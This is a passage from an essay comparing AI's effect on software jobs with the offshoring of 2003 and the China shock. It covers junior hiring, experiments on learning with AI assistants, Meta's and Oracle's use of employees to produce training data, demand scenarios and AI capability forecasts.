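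Firms that adopted Copilot because of a review hired about 40 percent fewer junior software engineers, with no clear change in the number of experienced ones. The juniors they hired had much the same education and experience as before. Newly hired experienced engineers were about 1.3 years further past their first degree and 4.7 percentage points more likely to have a postgraduate degree.

The 1.3-year estimate is hard to take literally because it is an average over all the firms that had a review, and only about one in five of them had adopted Copilot because of it. If those firms account for the whole effect, their new engineers must have had about six more years' experience than they would otherwise have had, a large increase given that experienced engineers averaged only 8.7 years to begin with. The estimate also has a wide margin of error, and its direction is more believable than its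 size.

Raymond and Dillon suggest that junior coding work is easier to give to AI because it comes in separate pieces that someone can specify, hand over and check with little effort. Experienced engineers combine coding with design and responsibility for how systems fit together. Beginners could still enter the field through other kinds of job. Before Copilot, 72 percent of junior technical staff started in jobs that mainly involved coding, such as software engineering or testing. With Copilot, the estimated share was 52 percent, and the rest started in areas such as infrastructure and security. These figures end in June 2025, so they are weak evidence about the coding agents of 2026.

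### Testing applicants

AI has also made it harder for employers to judge how skilled applicants are. Many employers used to set short programming puzzles like those on the website LeetCode. In *Learning to code, 1990s vs 2026*, the programmer Ayende says these puzzles were a good stand-in for what applicants knew, but does not know what should replace them. Good data on what employers now use are hard to find.

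An experiment by Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, suggests that employers who let applicants use agents would learn more from asking them to explain their code than from grading it. In the experiment, 54 computer science students built a small web game. Some used an agent that edited their code directly, while the others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write most of the code themselves. Students who had done better on an earlier web programming test built better games with the chatbot, but with the agent, the weaker students did about as well as the stronger ones. In both groups, the stronger students were better at answering questions about their own code afterwards.

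A ban on AI is hard to enforce unless someone watches. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports that in a pilot for an experiment on learning, 35 percent of the participants told to work without AI used it anyway. Job applicants have more to gain from cheating than those participants did.

### Do people learn less when AI helps?

In their main experiment, Shen and Tamkin gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to do two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. One task was to write a timer that printed every passing second while other parts of the program ran. Half of the programmers, chosen at random, could ask an AI chat assistant for help or for the complete answer. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI. Shen and Tamkin used screen recordings to make sure that nobody cheated.

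The group with AI scored 17 percent lower on the quiz and was not significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about debugging, probably because the programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them themselves. Shen and Tamkin also sorted the people with AI by how they had used it:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
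| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Started with questions, then let it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 4 | 31 | 24% |

These groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant. Those who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn.

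The Next Web's *Never-skilling* describes the participants in Shen and Tamkin's experiment as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years. The experiment therefore shows that programmers of all levels can learn less about a new tool when AI helps them, not that beginners never learn to program. Shen works with Anthropic through a fellowship and Tamkin is employed there, but the company has little to gain from this result. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with coding agents, which require less thought from the user.

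Balepur and colleagues' experiment with students gives some support to this. Students with the agent built better games in less time but understood their code much less. When all the students then extended their own games without an agent, the agent group did only slightly better, and that was because they had started from better code. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 85 percent of students who had worked without AI could accurately recall a line of their code straight afterwards, compared with 48 percent of those who had used it. The gap in what the two groups remembered was the same 48 hours later, so the students with AI had learned less rather than forgotten faster.

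Using AI does not always reduce learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews an experiment by Contractor and Reyes in which people who had used an AI assistant scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a later test without it. The gains were concentrated among people who had asked it to explain things. In another experiment, with about 1,000 high-school mathematics students, an ordinary AI tutor lowered later exam scores by 17 percent, while a version that gave hints instead of answers did no detectable harm. Researchers assigned the two versions at random, so differences in motivation cannot explain that result. Fan thinks the effect on learning depends on how much of the thinking people still do themselves, but says the evidence has not yet established this.

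None of these experiments followed beginners long enough to see what kind of programmers they became. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) estimates that a junior whose training suffered in 2025 would not be expected to do senior design work until 2030 to 2035, so any shortage of senior programmers would take years to appear. It also argues that people who cannot read and debug code cannot write a precise specification. If so, beginners cannot skip coding and go straight to directing agents. If agents fix 90 percent of bugs, the remaining 10 percent are likely to be the hardest, and therefore poorly suited to beginners who are learning to debug.

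### Training programmers like nurses

Russinovich and Hanselman want companies to keep hiring beginners and to accept that these hires will slow the work down at first. In InfoQ's *How Will We Train Developers If AI Does the Routine Work*, Hanselman compares their proposal to nursing, where an experienced nurse, called a preceptor, supervises a new nurse who is treating real patients. In software, each preceptor would take three to five beginners for at least a year. The beginners would help plan, debug and review real products, and the preceptor would explain decisions that experienced engineers usually make without comment.

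The coding assistant would have a mode for beginners. It would ask questions and let them attempt a solution before it wrote any code, then quiz them on the result. Preceptors could read the chat logs to see what each beginner had misunderstood. This resembles the hints that worked for the mathematics students, although Russinovich and Hanselman report no results from trying it with programmers. *Agents That Teach* (2026) proposes a less demanding agent that explains gaps in a developer's knowledge as they come up during ordinary work.

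Cost is the main obstacle to training beginners. A company with 100 beginners would need 20 to 33 preceptors, who are the engineers who gain most from working with agents. After a year or two, a competitor that had trained nobody could offer the beginners more money. Every company would benefit from a supply of experienced engineers but would prefer that someone else train them. LeadDev suggests that companies treat mentoring as a way to keep staff, which would help only if the people they train stay.

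### Is the bar falling instead?

Some people in the industry think AI is making software easier to get into. The blogger apenwarr argues in *Web Summit Vancouver 2026* (2026) that AI can raise the level at which the least skilled developers work, and that decades of automation have only created more engineering work. In *The role of junior developers in the world of LLMs*, Ayende accepts that employers expect more from even a basic program, but says that meeting this expectation is about as hard as it always was because the tools have improved too.

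Meiklejohn (2026), in *Software Engineering Is Becoming Civil Engineering*, thinks the skill required is falling for some work and rising for other work. Product managers, who decide what a product should do, can now build features themselves, but only if engineers have designed the underlying system well. In the online shop, a product manager could safely build the address change if the order system already refused any change after the warehouse had printed the label. Someone still has to design that rule, and someone who has never heard of a race condition may not realise it is missing. So building a feature now takes less skill, but the skill needed for a job as a software engineer probably hasn't fallen.

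The developer who blogs as "the human in the loop" worries instead that experience itself is losing value. The developer had spent years learning how payment systems work, including how to avoid charging a customer twice, and a finance company hired the developer partly for this knowledge. Then a manager complained that the design documents were taking too long and recommended using more AI. The models could supply most of what had taken the developer years to learn. Debugging skill lost value too, including for race conditions, so Russinovich and Hanselman's example may already be out of date. The developer now feels like an "off-the-shelf engineer" whom any other senior engineer with an AI model could replace.

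This is one developer's account, but better evidence does not contradict it. Aslanyan cites an Anthropic analysis of about 400,000 sessions with a coding agent, in which experts succeeded roughly twice as often as novices using the same model. That suggests expertise still matters, but the developer was comparing specialists with other senior engineers, not with novices. Specialist knowledge of payments could lose much of its value even if general engineering skill remains valuable.

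During the offshoring years, programmers were usually advised to learn their employer's business, and AI may have weakened only part of that advice. Models learn the rules of payment processing from manuals and articles, but the reasons one company treats an old customer's invoices differently may not be written down anywhere. Raymond and Dillon found that after a contract review, firms hired about 13 percent fewer experienced software engineers from outside, but filled as many of these jobs as before with existing employees. Knowing the company still seemed to have some value, at least until mid-2025.

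## Are programmers now training the AI that could replace them?

Many programmers are helping to train AI that does parts of their job, sometimes because their employer requires it and sometimes without knowing it. Meta and Oracle made large layoffs at about the same time as this work or within about a year of it. But nobody has shown that either company cut particular jobs because the people doing them had taught a model to do the work.

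Programmers have noticed the resemblance to the offshoring of 2003. In Go Make Things' *Training your replacement*, a web developer recalls companies that had their staff teach offshore workers, then laid off the whole team six months later. The developer is amazed that so many colleagues now "gleefully" train AI, but suspects that AI is a bubble, in which case it may not replace them.

Programmers' work reaches models in four main ways. In the example of the online shop that lets customers change a delivery address, they might look like this:

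| Route | What the programmer supplies | What a model could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Public code | The finished feature, if the shop publishes it | How people usually write such a feature |
| Paid coding tasks | A broken version of the feature, with tests that detect a correct repair | How to find and fix this kind of fault |
| Recordings | Clicks and keystrokes made while tracing a lost parcel | How to use the order system |
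| Instructions for agents | A note that the warehouse prints its labels at 4 p.m. | When this shop has to refuse a change |

Code, tasks and recordings can all change the model, which its owner can then sell to thousands of other companies. But an agent usually only reads its instructions when it starts work, so their contents can stay inside the company that uses it.

### Public code

A model learns from existing code by repeatedly predicting the next piece of a file. After each prediction, the training software slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model to make the right answer more likely. Useful patterns tend to appear in thousands of files, so it is very hard to trace what the model learned to any one programmer's code.

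Programmers published much of this code under open-source licences, which let anyone reuse it, usually on condition that they credit the author. According to National Law Review's *Court Rules in Landmark AI Code Generator Case*, some of these programmers sued Microsoft, GitHub and OpenAI, alleging that the companies had trained models on their code and that the resulting tools reproduced parts of it without credit. The court let the claim for breach of contract continue but dismissed several others, including one for unjust enrichment, which came closest to demanding a share of the profits. It also dismissed a claim under a copyright law that protects authors' notices, because the programmers had not met a requirement that the copies be identical. In February 2026 they asked an appeals court to rule that no such requirement exists, but the judges seemed sceptical, as Miller and Robertson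 (2026) reported in *Developers asking to revive US copyright claim against AI companies*.

The lawsuit concerns credit and licence terms, so even a complete victory might not give programmers any say over how AI affects their jobs. Public code is the route least like the handovers of 2003, because nobody asked these programmers to train anything, and someone who published code in 2012 could not have known it would help a model write software.

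GitHub also announced in *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) that from 24 April it would train models on what users of the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans typed, Copilot's answers, and the surrounding code, unless those users opted out. The data include file names and project structure, according to The Decoder's *GitHub will use Copilot interaction data to train AI models*. GitHub's product chief, Mario Rodriguez, said that training on data from Microsoft employees had already led users to accept more of Copilot's suggestions.

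The change did not affect customers on the Business and Enterprise plans, so a bank's programmers are excluded automatically, while a freelancer who pays for Pro has to find the setting and switch it off. GitHub may have expected companies to reject a tool that learned from their private code. Individual users can also refuse, but few have a lawyer to review the terms.

### Writing problems that models cannot solve

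AI companies also pay people to write coding problems that their models cannot yet solve, with tests that check the answers. The model attempts each problem many times, and training makes the approaches that passed the tests more likely. The company can reuse the problem for its next model, even if the author has left by then.

Contractors have done much of the work of producing training data. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* says Scale AI built its business on data from contractors. Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale in June 2025 and put Scale's co-founder, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new AI team.

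In spring 2026, Meta gave similar work to its own engineers. It moved about 6,500 engineers and product managers into a unit called Applied AI, according to the news site The State of AI. Most found out from an unexpected email, and those who did not want to join had to leave Meta. Some had to write two problems a week, and one employee called the unit "literally the gulag". Those who joined kept their high salaries, although contractors do comparable work for a fraction of the price.

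Meta also laid off about 10 percent of its staff in May. Gergely Orosz reported in *The Pulse* that infrastructure and product teams lost a further 20 to 30 percent of their engineers to the training work, and that Meta had wanted to shrink teams by 60 percent because of AI. Engineers who had just seen colleagues laid off had good reason to wonder what the training was for, though the new coding problems are very unlikely to have caused those layoffs, since the unit was only weeks old.

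The choice between joining and leaving resembles the one some programmers faced in 2003, but the engineers at Meta had no leaving date, and nobody had told them that a model would take their jobs. The Next Web's *‘It’s literally the gulag’* reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, later promised no more company-wide layoffs in 2026. The State of AI says Meta also loosened the rules on reassignment, which a spokesperson described as giving employees more flexibility.

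Engineers outside the unit contributed too. Maher Saba, the vice president in charge of it, asked engineers across Meta to make at least one code change a week with MetaCode, the company's coding agent. He encouraged them to fix the agent's mistakes and submit the corrections. This resembles the stage of a knowledge transfer when the newcomers did the work and the departing staff corrected them. Saba told staff that their feedback had already improved one model and that the corrections would help train the next, according to The Information. The engineers therefore learned that their work had an effect, but not whether anyone would lose a job because of it.

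### Recording people at work

A recording captures what was on the screen and what the person did next. A model trained on enough of these examples can learn to choose the right menu or button itself.

In April 2026 Meta told its American employees that a programme called the Model Capability Initiative would record their mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, and occasionally capture images of their screens. Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, wrote that AI agents would eventually "primarily do the work" while employees would "direct, review and help them improve". Meta said it would not use the recordings in performance reviews. When an employee asked about opting out, Bosworth replied that this was impossible on a work laptop. Platformer mentions no extra pay for taking part. It also reports that privacy and employment laws in Europe prevented Meta from recording staff there.

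The recordings seem to have threatened programmers less directly than the coding problems did. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data* (2026) quotes an announcement in which Meta said that models were already very good at technical skills like coding but lacked practice with things like dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts. People in almost any office job use these.

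Meta confirmed in the same week that it would lay off about 8,000 people and leave 6,000 vacancies unfilled. It presented the cuts as a push for efficiency while spending up to $135 billion in a year on AI infrastructure. The recording had barely begun, so Meta cannot have used it to train a model to do those 8,000 jobs.

In June a Meta engineer discovered that people across the company could access the recorded data. WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program* reports that the exposed data filled 45,000 database tables and included private conversations and information about performance. Meta said it had no sign that any employee had looked at the data improperly, but it suspended the programme. The programme was still suspended in September, and Meta said participation would be optional if it resumed.

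Meta has not said whether it ever trained a model on the recordings, so an employee whose screen it recorded for weeks may or may not have helped train an agent. Fluno, by contrast, sat with the people who took over at Siemens and knew how little experience they had.

### Documenting the job for a company's own AI

The cases at Oracle most closely resemble the old handovers. More than 600 laid-off employees of the software company signed a letter to its management in April 2026. They say Oracle used them to train AI systems and then fired them, according to *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push* (Bansal, 2026).

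One of them had worked at Oracle as a technical writer and instructor across three decades. In 2025 the company asked her team to write down how they did some of their work so it could train its AI. On 31 March 2026 her manager phoned to say she had lost her job. Another former employee also trained AI on her work. She feared the outcome but felt she had no choice, because only the AI tools let her keep up with her workload.

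"Training" here could mean that Oracle adjusted a model using the documents, or that it simply gave them to a chatbot to look things up in. Either way, the company keeps a written account of the job after the employee leaves, as Siemens did when Tata's staff wrote down what the Americans taught them. But a company can run many copies of an AI agent from the same instructions, while a newcomer in 2003 could do only one person's work.

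Oracle has linked job cuts to AI, but not to this documentation. *Oracle laid off 21,000 employees over the past year* (Moon, 2026) reports from a company filing that Oracle had 141,000 employees, down from 162,000 a year earlier, and that it gave AI as one of the reasons. The 21,000 in the title is the net fall in staff, so the number of layoffs may differ. Oracle made more cuts in September. *Oracle told staff on Monday that Monday was their last working day* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes how little warning people got.

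Oracle also needed money to build data centres, which would have been a reason to cut staff even if its AI could not do their work. The technical writer said the company's chatbots saved her team no time, which suggests that the AI could not. If she was right, Oracle may have lost her knowledge without replacing it. Managers may still have expected the AI to take over soon.

### Why refusing has less effect

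At Siemens, about 15 programmers knew the systems, and the company had set a deadline for Tata to understand them. If one programmer had refused to help, Siemens would have lost about 7 percent of the people who could explain the work. If all 6,500 people in Meta's Applied AI unit wrote two problems a week, one refusal would reduce the weekly total from 13,000 to 12,998. Meta could also buy more problems from contractors.

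Programmers who train AI also have more trouble knowing what to ask for. The estimated saving at Siemens was $750,000 a year, or $50,000 for each programmer, so the programmers there could at least have argued for a share of a known amount. The value of a coding problem is much harder to estimate. Suppose writing one takes half a week of an engineer's time, which costs the company about $1,900 at a salary of $200,000. The problem would be worth $10,000 if it improved a model enough to save 1,000 customers $10 each, but nothing if the model would have learned the same thing from someone else's problem. Neither the engineer nor the company is likely to know which is true, so they have little to bargain over except the time it took.

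The timing of the layoff notice also matters. In 2003 the employer needed people for the handover, so it had to tell them about the layoff in advance and give them a reason to stay. At Oracle, the technical writer's team had documented its work before she knew she would lose her job, so the company already had the documentation by the time she had a reason to bargain.

The programmer who trains an AI may also not be the one who loses work to it. An engineer at Meta might keep a well-paid job for years while an insurance company in Ohio hires fewer programmers because it uses a model that learned from the engineer's corrections. Asking for the engineer's consent or paying the engineer more would not help the programmers in Ohio. In 2003, the person who trained a replacement was usually the one who lost the job, so severance at least went to the person who was harmed.

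Some programmers may still gain bargaining power. Each time a model can solve a set of problems, the AI company needs harder ones, and fewer people can write them. Instructions for agents also go out of date when a business changes its systems, so someone has to keep correcting them. Both kinds of work favour experienced engineers, who were already in a better position than beginners.

### What workers asked for, and what they got

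In *Petition Against Meta's Model Capability Initiative*, a text that the forum user zeroonetwothree shared online, Meta employees mainly demanded that the company stop collecting data on their computer use to train AI. They also said that nobody had shown them a completed privacy review, although Bosworth had told staff that one had been done. Futurism quotes their objection to companies "nonconsensually extracting their data". On 12 May, employees left flyers calling the recording programme an "Employee Data Extraction Factory" in meeting rooms, in toilets and by vending machines, according to The Next Web's *Meta employees protest new mouse-tracking software days before mass layoffs* (2026).

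Meta first made a small concession, letting staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or request an exemption (Toohey, 2026, *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*). More than 1,500 people had signed the petition by then, and the total later passed 1,800. That is a little over 2 percent of Meta's roughly 80,000 employees, though many who disliked the programme may have been afraid to sign. Meta suspended the recording only after the data exposure, so the protest may have mattered less than the security failure. But the campaigners had warned that the programme would capture sensitive information, which must have made the failure harder to play down.

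In *To: Oracle Leadership* (2026), workers laid off by Oracle demanded 16 weeks' pay plus two weeks for each year of service. The company was offering four weeks plus one for each year. Someone with ten years' service would get 36 weeks' pay under the workers' proposal and 14 under Oracle's. The workers also wanted six months of health insurance, the company shares they would have received within six months, and either career services or $5,000 for retraining. Some of them held H-1B visas and would have to leave the country unless they quickly found another employer, so the group asked Oracle to keep them formally employed until at least June.

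None of their demands concerned the training data. They did not ask Oracle to delete what they had written or to pay for using it after they left. This was probably sensible, because people about to lose their health insurance have more urgent needs, and the value of the documents would have been very hard to prove. Oracle refused to negotiate with them as a group. They then sent individual letters, and an organiser told Bansal that unnamed personnel staff answered through a ticketing system without giving reasons.

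A union could negotiate before the company has the data, while workers can still withhold it. Meta employees in London have been recruiting for United Tech and Allied Workers, a branch of a British union, and one organiser said they needed 500 members to win recognition. At Google, the Alphabet Workers Union wants the company to offer voluntary departures before it forces anyone out. Emily Mazo of Columbia University, who studies how technology workers organise, suggests laws that would protect workers from replacement by automation and give their elected representatives seats on company boards.

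Few programmers have a union to do this for them. Mazo puts union membership in the American technology industry at just under 6 percent. The first recognised majority union of software engineers in the United States dates only from 2019, and its members worked in Pittsburgh for HCL Technologies, an Indian outsourcing company.

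## Where does the comparison between offshoring and AI hold, and where does it fail?

Offshoring and AI both make it much cheaper to turn a clear specification into code. In both cases, the number of jobs that remain depends on how much more software customers buy once it costs less. The comparison is weakest on the limits to offshoring. India had a limited number of programmers, their pay rose, and they left most of the design and checking to people in America. Companies can run many copies of an AI model, and models are getting better at design and checking.

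### What the two have in common

Offshoring and AI both work best when someone can describe the task precisely, so programmers now write specifications for coding agents much as Barry-Wehmiller's staff wrote them for developers in India.

Offshoring and AI both also create more checking, as RadioShack found when it had to hire temporary testers. Narayanan and Kapoor cite SWE-chat, a dataset of coding sessions in which only 44 percent of the code that agents wrote ended up in the changes developers saved. Changes that agents wrote with little supervision introduced security flaws at nine times the rate of human-written changes. The developers had volunteered to share their sessions, so they may not be typical. Simon Willison, a well-known developer, says supervising agents leaves him mentally exhausted by 11 a.m.

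### How much would demand have to grow?

Suppose a software project costs $100,000, of which $40,000 is for coding, and coding becomes 80 percent cheaper. Indian suppliers promised the same saving in 2003. The 40 percent share for coding is also realistic. In a study described by Wladawsky-Berger (2026), about 6,000 Microsoft developers spent 39 percent of a typical day on writing and reading code, debugging, running tests and documentation.

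Coding now costs $8,000 and the whole project $68,000. How many more projects customers must buy to keep the same amount of American labour employed depends on who gets the $8,000 and what happens to the other $60,000:

| | Cost of a project | American labour in it | Extra projects needed | Rise in total spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American programmers do the coding in a fifth of the time | $68,000 | $68,000 | 47% | 0% |
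| The $8,000 goes to an Indian supplier or an AI company | $68,000 | $60,000 | 67% | 13% |
| The same, but specification and checking cost $10,000 more | $78,000 | $70,000 | 43% | 11% |
| The $8,000 goes to an AI company, and AI halves the other work | $38,000 | $30,000 | 233% | 27% |

In the second row, for example, each project contains 60 percent as much American labour as before, so customers have to buy 1.67 times as many projects (100 ÷ 60). The table assumes that wages stay the same and that customers get the whole saving. If companies keep some of it as profit, demand will grow less.

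Even if total labour holds steady, the mix of work changes. In the first row, 47 percent more projects means 47 percent more specification, design and checking, but 71 percent less coding. As was true after 2000, someone who only writes code benefits from the growth only by learning to do the other work.

Bessen gives a reason for optimism about demand. Between 2003 and 2025, software output per developer rose by 150 percent, but total output grew even faster, so there were more developers at the end. The first three rows of the table need a smaller increase than that. However, the software industry had 22 years to absorb those gains. At Bessen's estimated growth rate of 9.3 percent a year, output would take a little over four years to rise by 47 percent, nearly six to rise by 67 percent, and more than 13 to rise by 233 percent. If costs fall faster than customers think of new things to buy,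 jobs will disappear in the meantime.

Demand can also stop growing. Bessen describes how machines eliminated most of the labour needed to make cloth in the nineteenth century, yet textile employment grew because cheaper cloth led people to buy far more of it. By the mid-twentieth century people had most of the cloth they wanted, and lower prices no longer increased sales much. Narayanan and Kapoor think software is far from that point, since almost all office work can use more of it. They are probably right, but the last row of the table requires customers to buy more than three times as much software, and a company might run short of good ideas for software well before it ran out of possible uses.

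### Limits that applied to offshoring

Indian suppliers could grow only as fast as they could hire and train people. MIT Technology Review's *India Warily Eyes AI* (2017) put employment in the industry at nearly four million, after about two decades of rapid growth. Pay also rose. K.S. Sunil Kumar, an engineer in Bangalore who designed aircraft components for foreign clients, earned close to $17,000 a year in 2017, almost three times the average reported for Indian programmers in 2003. This comparison exaggerates the increase, because Kumar had many years of experience and was not a programmer. But by 2017 even Infosys and Tata Consultancy Services had moved some work to Manila, where labour was cheaper.

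Rising pay in India gave American programmers some protection, because each increase made moving the next project less worthwhile. AI companies do not face rising wages in the same way, but they need chips and data centres, which take time to build. *AI versus the China Shock*, by the Economic Innovation Group, a research organisation in Washington, reports that prices of information-processing equipment are rising at their fastest pace since 1959. This limits how many copies of a model a company can run, at least for now. But a company with enough hardware can start another copy at once, while Tata's employees needed weeks at Siemens just to learn the systems.

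Distance also slowed offshore work. If a programmer in Mumbai found a specification unclear after the American office had closed, the answer came the next day. An AI agent can ask its question while the person who wrote the specification is still at work. This makes it practical to give an agent jobs that would have been too small or too vague to send abroad, such as a two-hour repair that nobody has described properly.

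Experience also spread slowly among offshore teams. A team that had learned one client's system could not pass all of that knowledge to a team working for another client, and people who left took some of it with them. When an AI company improves a model, every customer can use the new version, although each customer still has to provide the details of its own business.

### Can people keep the deciding and checking?

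After 2000, programmers could move into design, project management and other work that Indian suppliers did much less often. The main disagreement about AI and programming jobs is whether such a move will work again.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that it will. They divide software work into three layers: deciding what to build, executing it, and delivering something that people have tested and will answer for. They say AI has compressed execution and left the other two layers largely unchanged. They cite the study of more than 100,000 developers in which releases rose much less than coding did. Wladawsky-Berger puts the increases with agents that work alongside the developer at 741 percent for lines of code and 20 percent for releases.

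Something other than writing code was clearly holding these developers back. But the figures cover only the tools they were using, so they cannot show whether better tools will speed up the other layers. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore give separate reasons for expecting those layers to last.

They argue that once AI can make a decision well, every competitor can use it to make that decision equally well, so companies gain an advantage only from harder decisions that people still make. Software also keeps getting more complex, so they see no end to this move toward harder decisions. In the online shop, an agent might set the rules for changing a delivery address, and the staff could then decide whether the shop should run its own vans.

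This explains why human decisions could stay valuable, but not why making them would take as many people. The shop may have needed five engineers to work out dozens of small rules, but it may need only one or two people to decide about the vans.

Narayanan and Kapoor say that today's AI is too unreliable for companies to deliver important software without testing and understanding it. Better AI could remove this limit, and developers already delegate code review to AI more than other kinds of supervision. Their stronger point is that society can choose to keep people accountable through laws and norms even after the technical problems are solved, as liability laws and industry rules already do in part. But a rule that an engineer must approve each release does not determine how many engineers are needed. If agents do most of the checking, an engineer who now approves one release a day might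 approve ten.

Narayanan and Kapoor compare the future engineer to a crane operator, who controls a machine that does the lifting. One crane operator can move what would otherwise take a large crew, so the same amount of construction needs fewer workers. The number of operators can still grow if people put up many more buildings, and the number of engineers would likewise depend on demand for their work.

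They are also sceptical that people in other occupations will build most of the software themselves. People hoped that FORTRAN, COBOL and SQL, programming languages from the 1950s to the 1970s, would remove the need for programmers, but none of them did. The barrier was the need for good judgement, rather than the grammar of the language. This is a good reason to distrust such predictions, but an agent can, at least some of the time, ask what the user meant and point out that a plan would make fraud easier, which was not possible with those languages.

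Their essay is about total demand for engineers. They accept that individual engineers could struggle in their careers, depending on their seniority, location, type of employer and ability to adapt.

### Forecasts of AI that outperforms experts

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on models improving much more slowly than the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, expects. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo gave even odds that an "Automated Coder" would exist by mid-2028, having previously said late 2029. An AI company with an Automated Coder would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

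In November the group moved its forecasts earlier again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The group predicts that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. With such AI, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The group also gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

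Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on an estimate by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate from this that AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, the chance of so large an effect by November was less than 4 percent even in their most aggressive model.

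Lifland and colleagues then extended several trends, most of which put the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. Their own model, adjusted to match METR's estimate, gave a middle date of February 2027. The methods agree fairly well, but they are not independent. METR's estimate and a graph of how much research has been automated both come from one company, and another method uses people's own reports of how much AI helps them, which Lifland and colleagues say may be too optimistic. They do not yet know why their earlier model was wrong, so the exact dates deserve less confidence than the finding that progress has sped up.

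An Automated Coder would not necessarily put every programmer out of work. It is defined as an AI that a company would keep over its engineers if it had to choose between them. A large farm might rather lose its workers than its tractors and still employ people to drive them. Similarly, an AI company could prefer AI to engineers and still get more done with both.

AI that beat top experts at virtually every task would be different, because it could also decide what to build and check the result. People would keep these jobs only where customers or the law required a human, or where there was too little hardware to run enough AI. If the forecast for 2027 is right, offshoring will be a poor guide to what programmers should do next, because programmers who lost coding work to it could still move to tasks that offshore workers rarely did.

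### The China shock

Economists have also compared AI with the "China shock", the loss of American manufacturing jobs as imports from China grew rapidly in the 2000s. In *‘The gains will be substantial’*, Rogelberg (2026) reports that Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, thinks AI is "following the same playbook" and finds this encouraging. National unemployment stayed low after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. Cheaper Chinese parts helped American manufacturers, whose real value added (what they produce minus the materials and services they buy) rose by 50 percent by 2024. Slok expects AI to create more than enough opportunities to replace the jobs it eliminates.

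Slok's figures support the claim that the economy as a whole gained, but they are not reassuring for programmers. American manufacturers produced more with fewer workers, so demand did not preserve manufacturing jobs. National unemployment was also low even though, as EIG describes, there were towns where the lost jobs were never replaced and many people stopped looking for work.

David Autor, one of the economists who named the China shock, told a podcast that AI would not be a repeat of it "in any sense". Competition from Chinese imports forced American companies to cut prices, whereas AI will make many companies more productive. Autor still expects AI to displace workers, but by taking over particular functions across many industries.

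AI looks more like the offshoring of programming than like Chinese imports in two ways. Banks and manufacturers chose to send coding to India because it saved them money, and the people who had done that work before were spread across many industries.

EIG also rejects the comparison with the China shock, but concludes that AI should do less damage. It compares the workers most exposed to Chinese imports with those in occupations where AI could at least halve the time that many tasks take:

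| | Most exposed to Chinese imports | Exposed to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of American workers | 5% | Less than 1% to 27%, depending on the cut-off |
| Have an advanced degree | 6% | 18% |
| Are in the top third of earners | About a third | 43% |
| Exposure of the ten hardest-hit areas, relative to the average | 5.8 times | 1.2 times |

The figures for degrees and earnings use the broadest definition of exposure to AI, which covers occupations where AI could do at least half of the tasks. With narrower definitions, the exposed workers are even better educated and better paid.

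The China shock hurt low-paid workers most. Over 16 years, low-wage workers in the industries most exposed to imports lost about 1.2 years' worth of their initial earnings, compared with similar workers elsewhere. The best-paid third lost almost nothing. EIG thinks educated workers recover better because they are more willing to move and have skills that other employers want. Professionals who lost their jobs in 2003 and 2004 found work more often than factory workers did, which partly supports this view.

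But well-paid workers could escape Chinese competition by changing industry. By EIG's measure, 82 percent of American workers were in industries with no exposure to it, so an accountant at a toy manufacturer could move to a hospital. Changing industry may help programmers less when AI reduces their employer's need for coding, because employers in other industries have the same tools. Ebenstein and colleagues found that changing occupation cost workers a large part of their pay, and programmers may have to change occupation if demand for their skills falls everywhere.

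The evidence on recovery also comes from people who already had jobs, but the fall in employment in exposed occupations since 2022 has been mainly among young people. A graduate who never gets a first programming job has no earlier salary to recover and little experience to offer another employer.

EIG thinks AI is unlikely to arrive faster and affect far more people than Chinese imports did, because hardware is in short supply. It adds that lower interest rates would do more against a national slump than they could for a few manufacturing towns. That is true of employment in general, but lower rates would not bring back programming jobs if companies could have AI do the extra work. EIG accepts that comparisons with history would be pointless if a shock were large enough to upend the job market overnight.

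### India as a test

If AI first takes over the kind of work that companies once sent abroad, India's software industry should be among the first to suffer. So far the industry has had to cut its prices and has grown slowly, but it has not shrunk. The table gives estimates by the industry association Nasscom for Indian financial years, which end in March, taken from Nasscom's *India’s tech industry continues to redefine AI-led transformation, efficiency and skilling* (2026) and DQ India's *Nasscom outlook*.

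| | 2024–25 | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $297 billion | $315 billion |
| Exports | $233 billion | $246 billion |
| Employees | 5.82 million | 5.95 million |
| Net jobs added | 133,000 | 135,000 |

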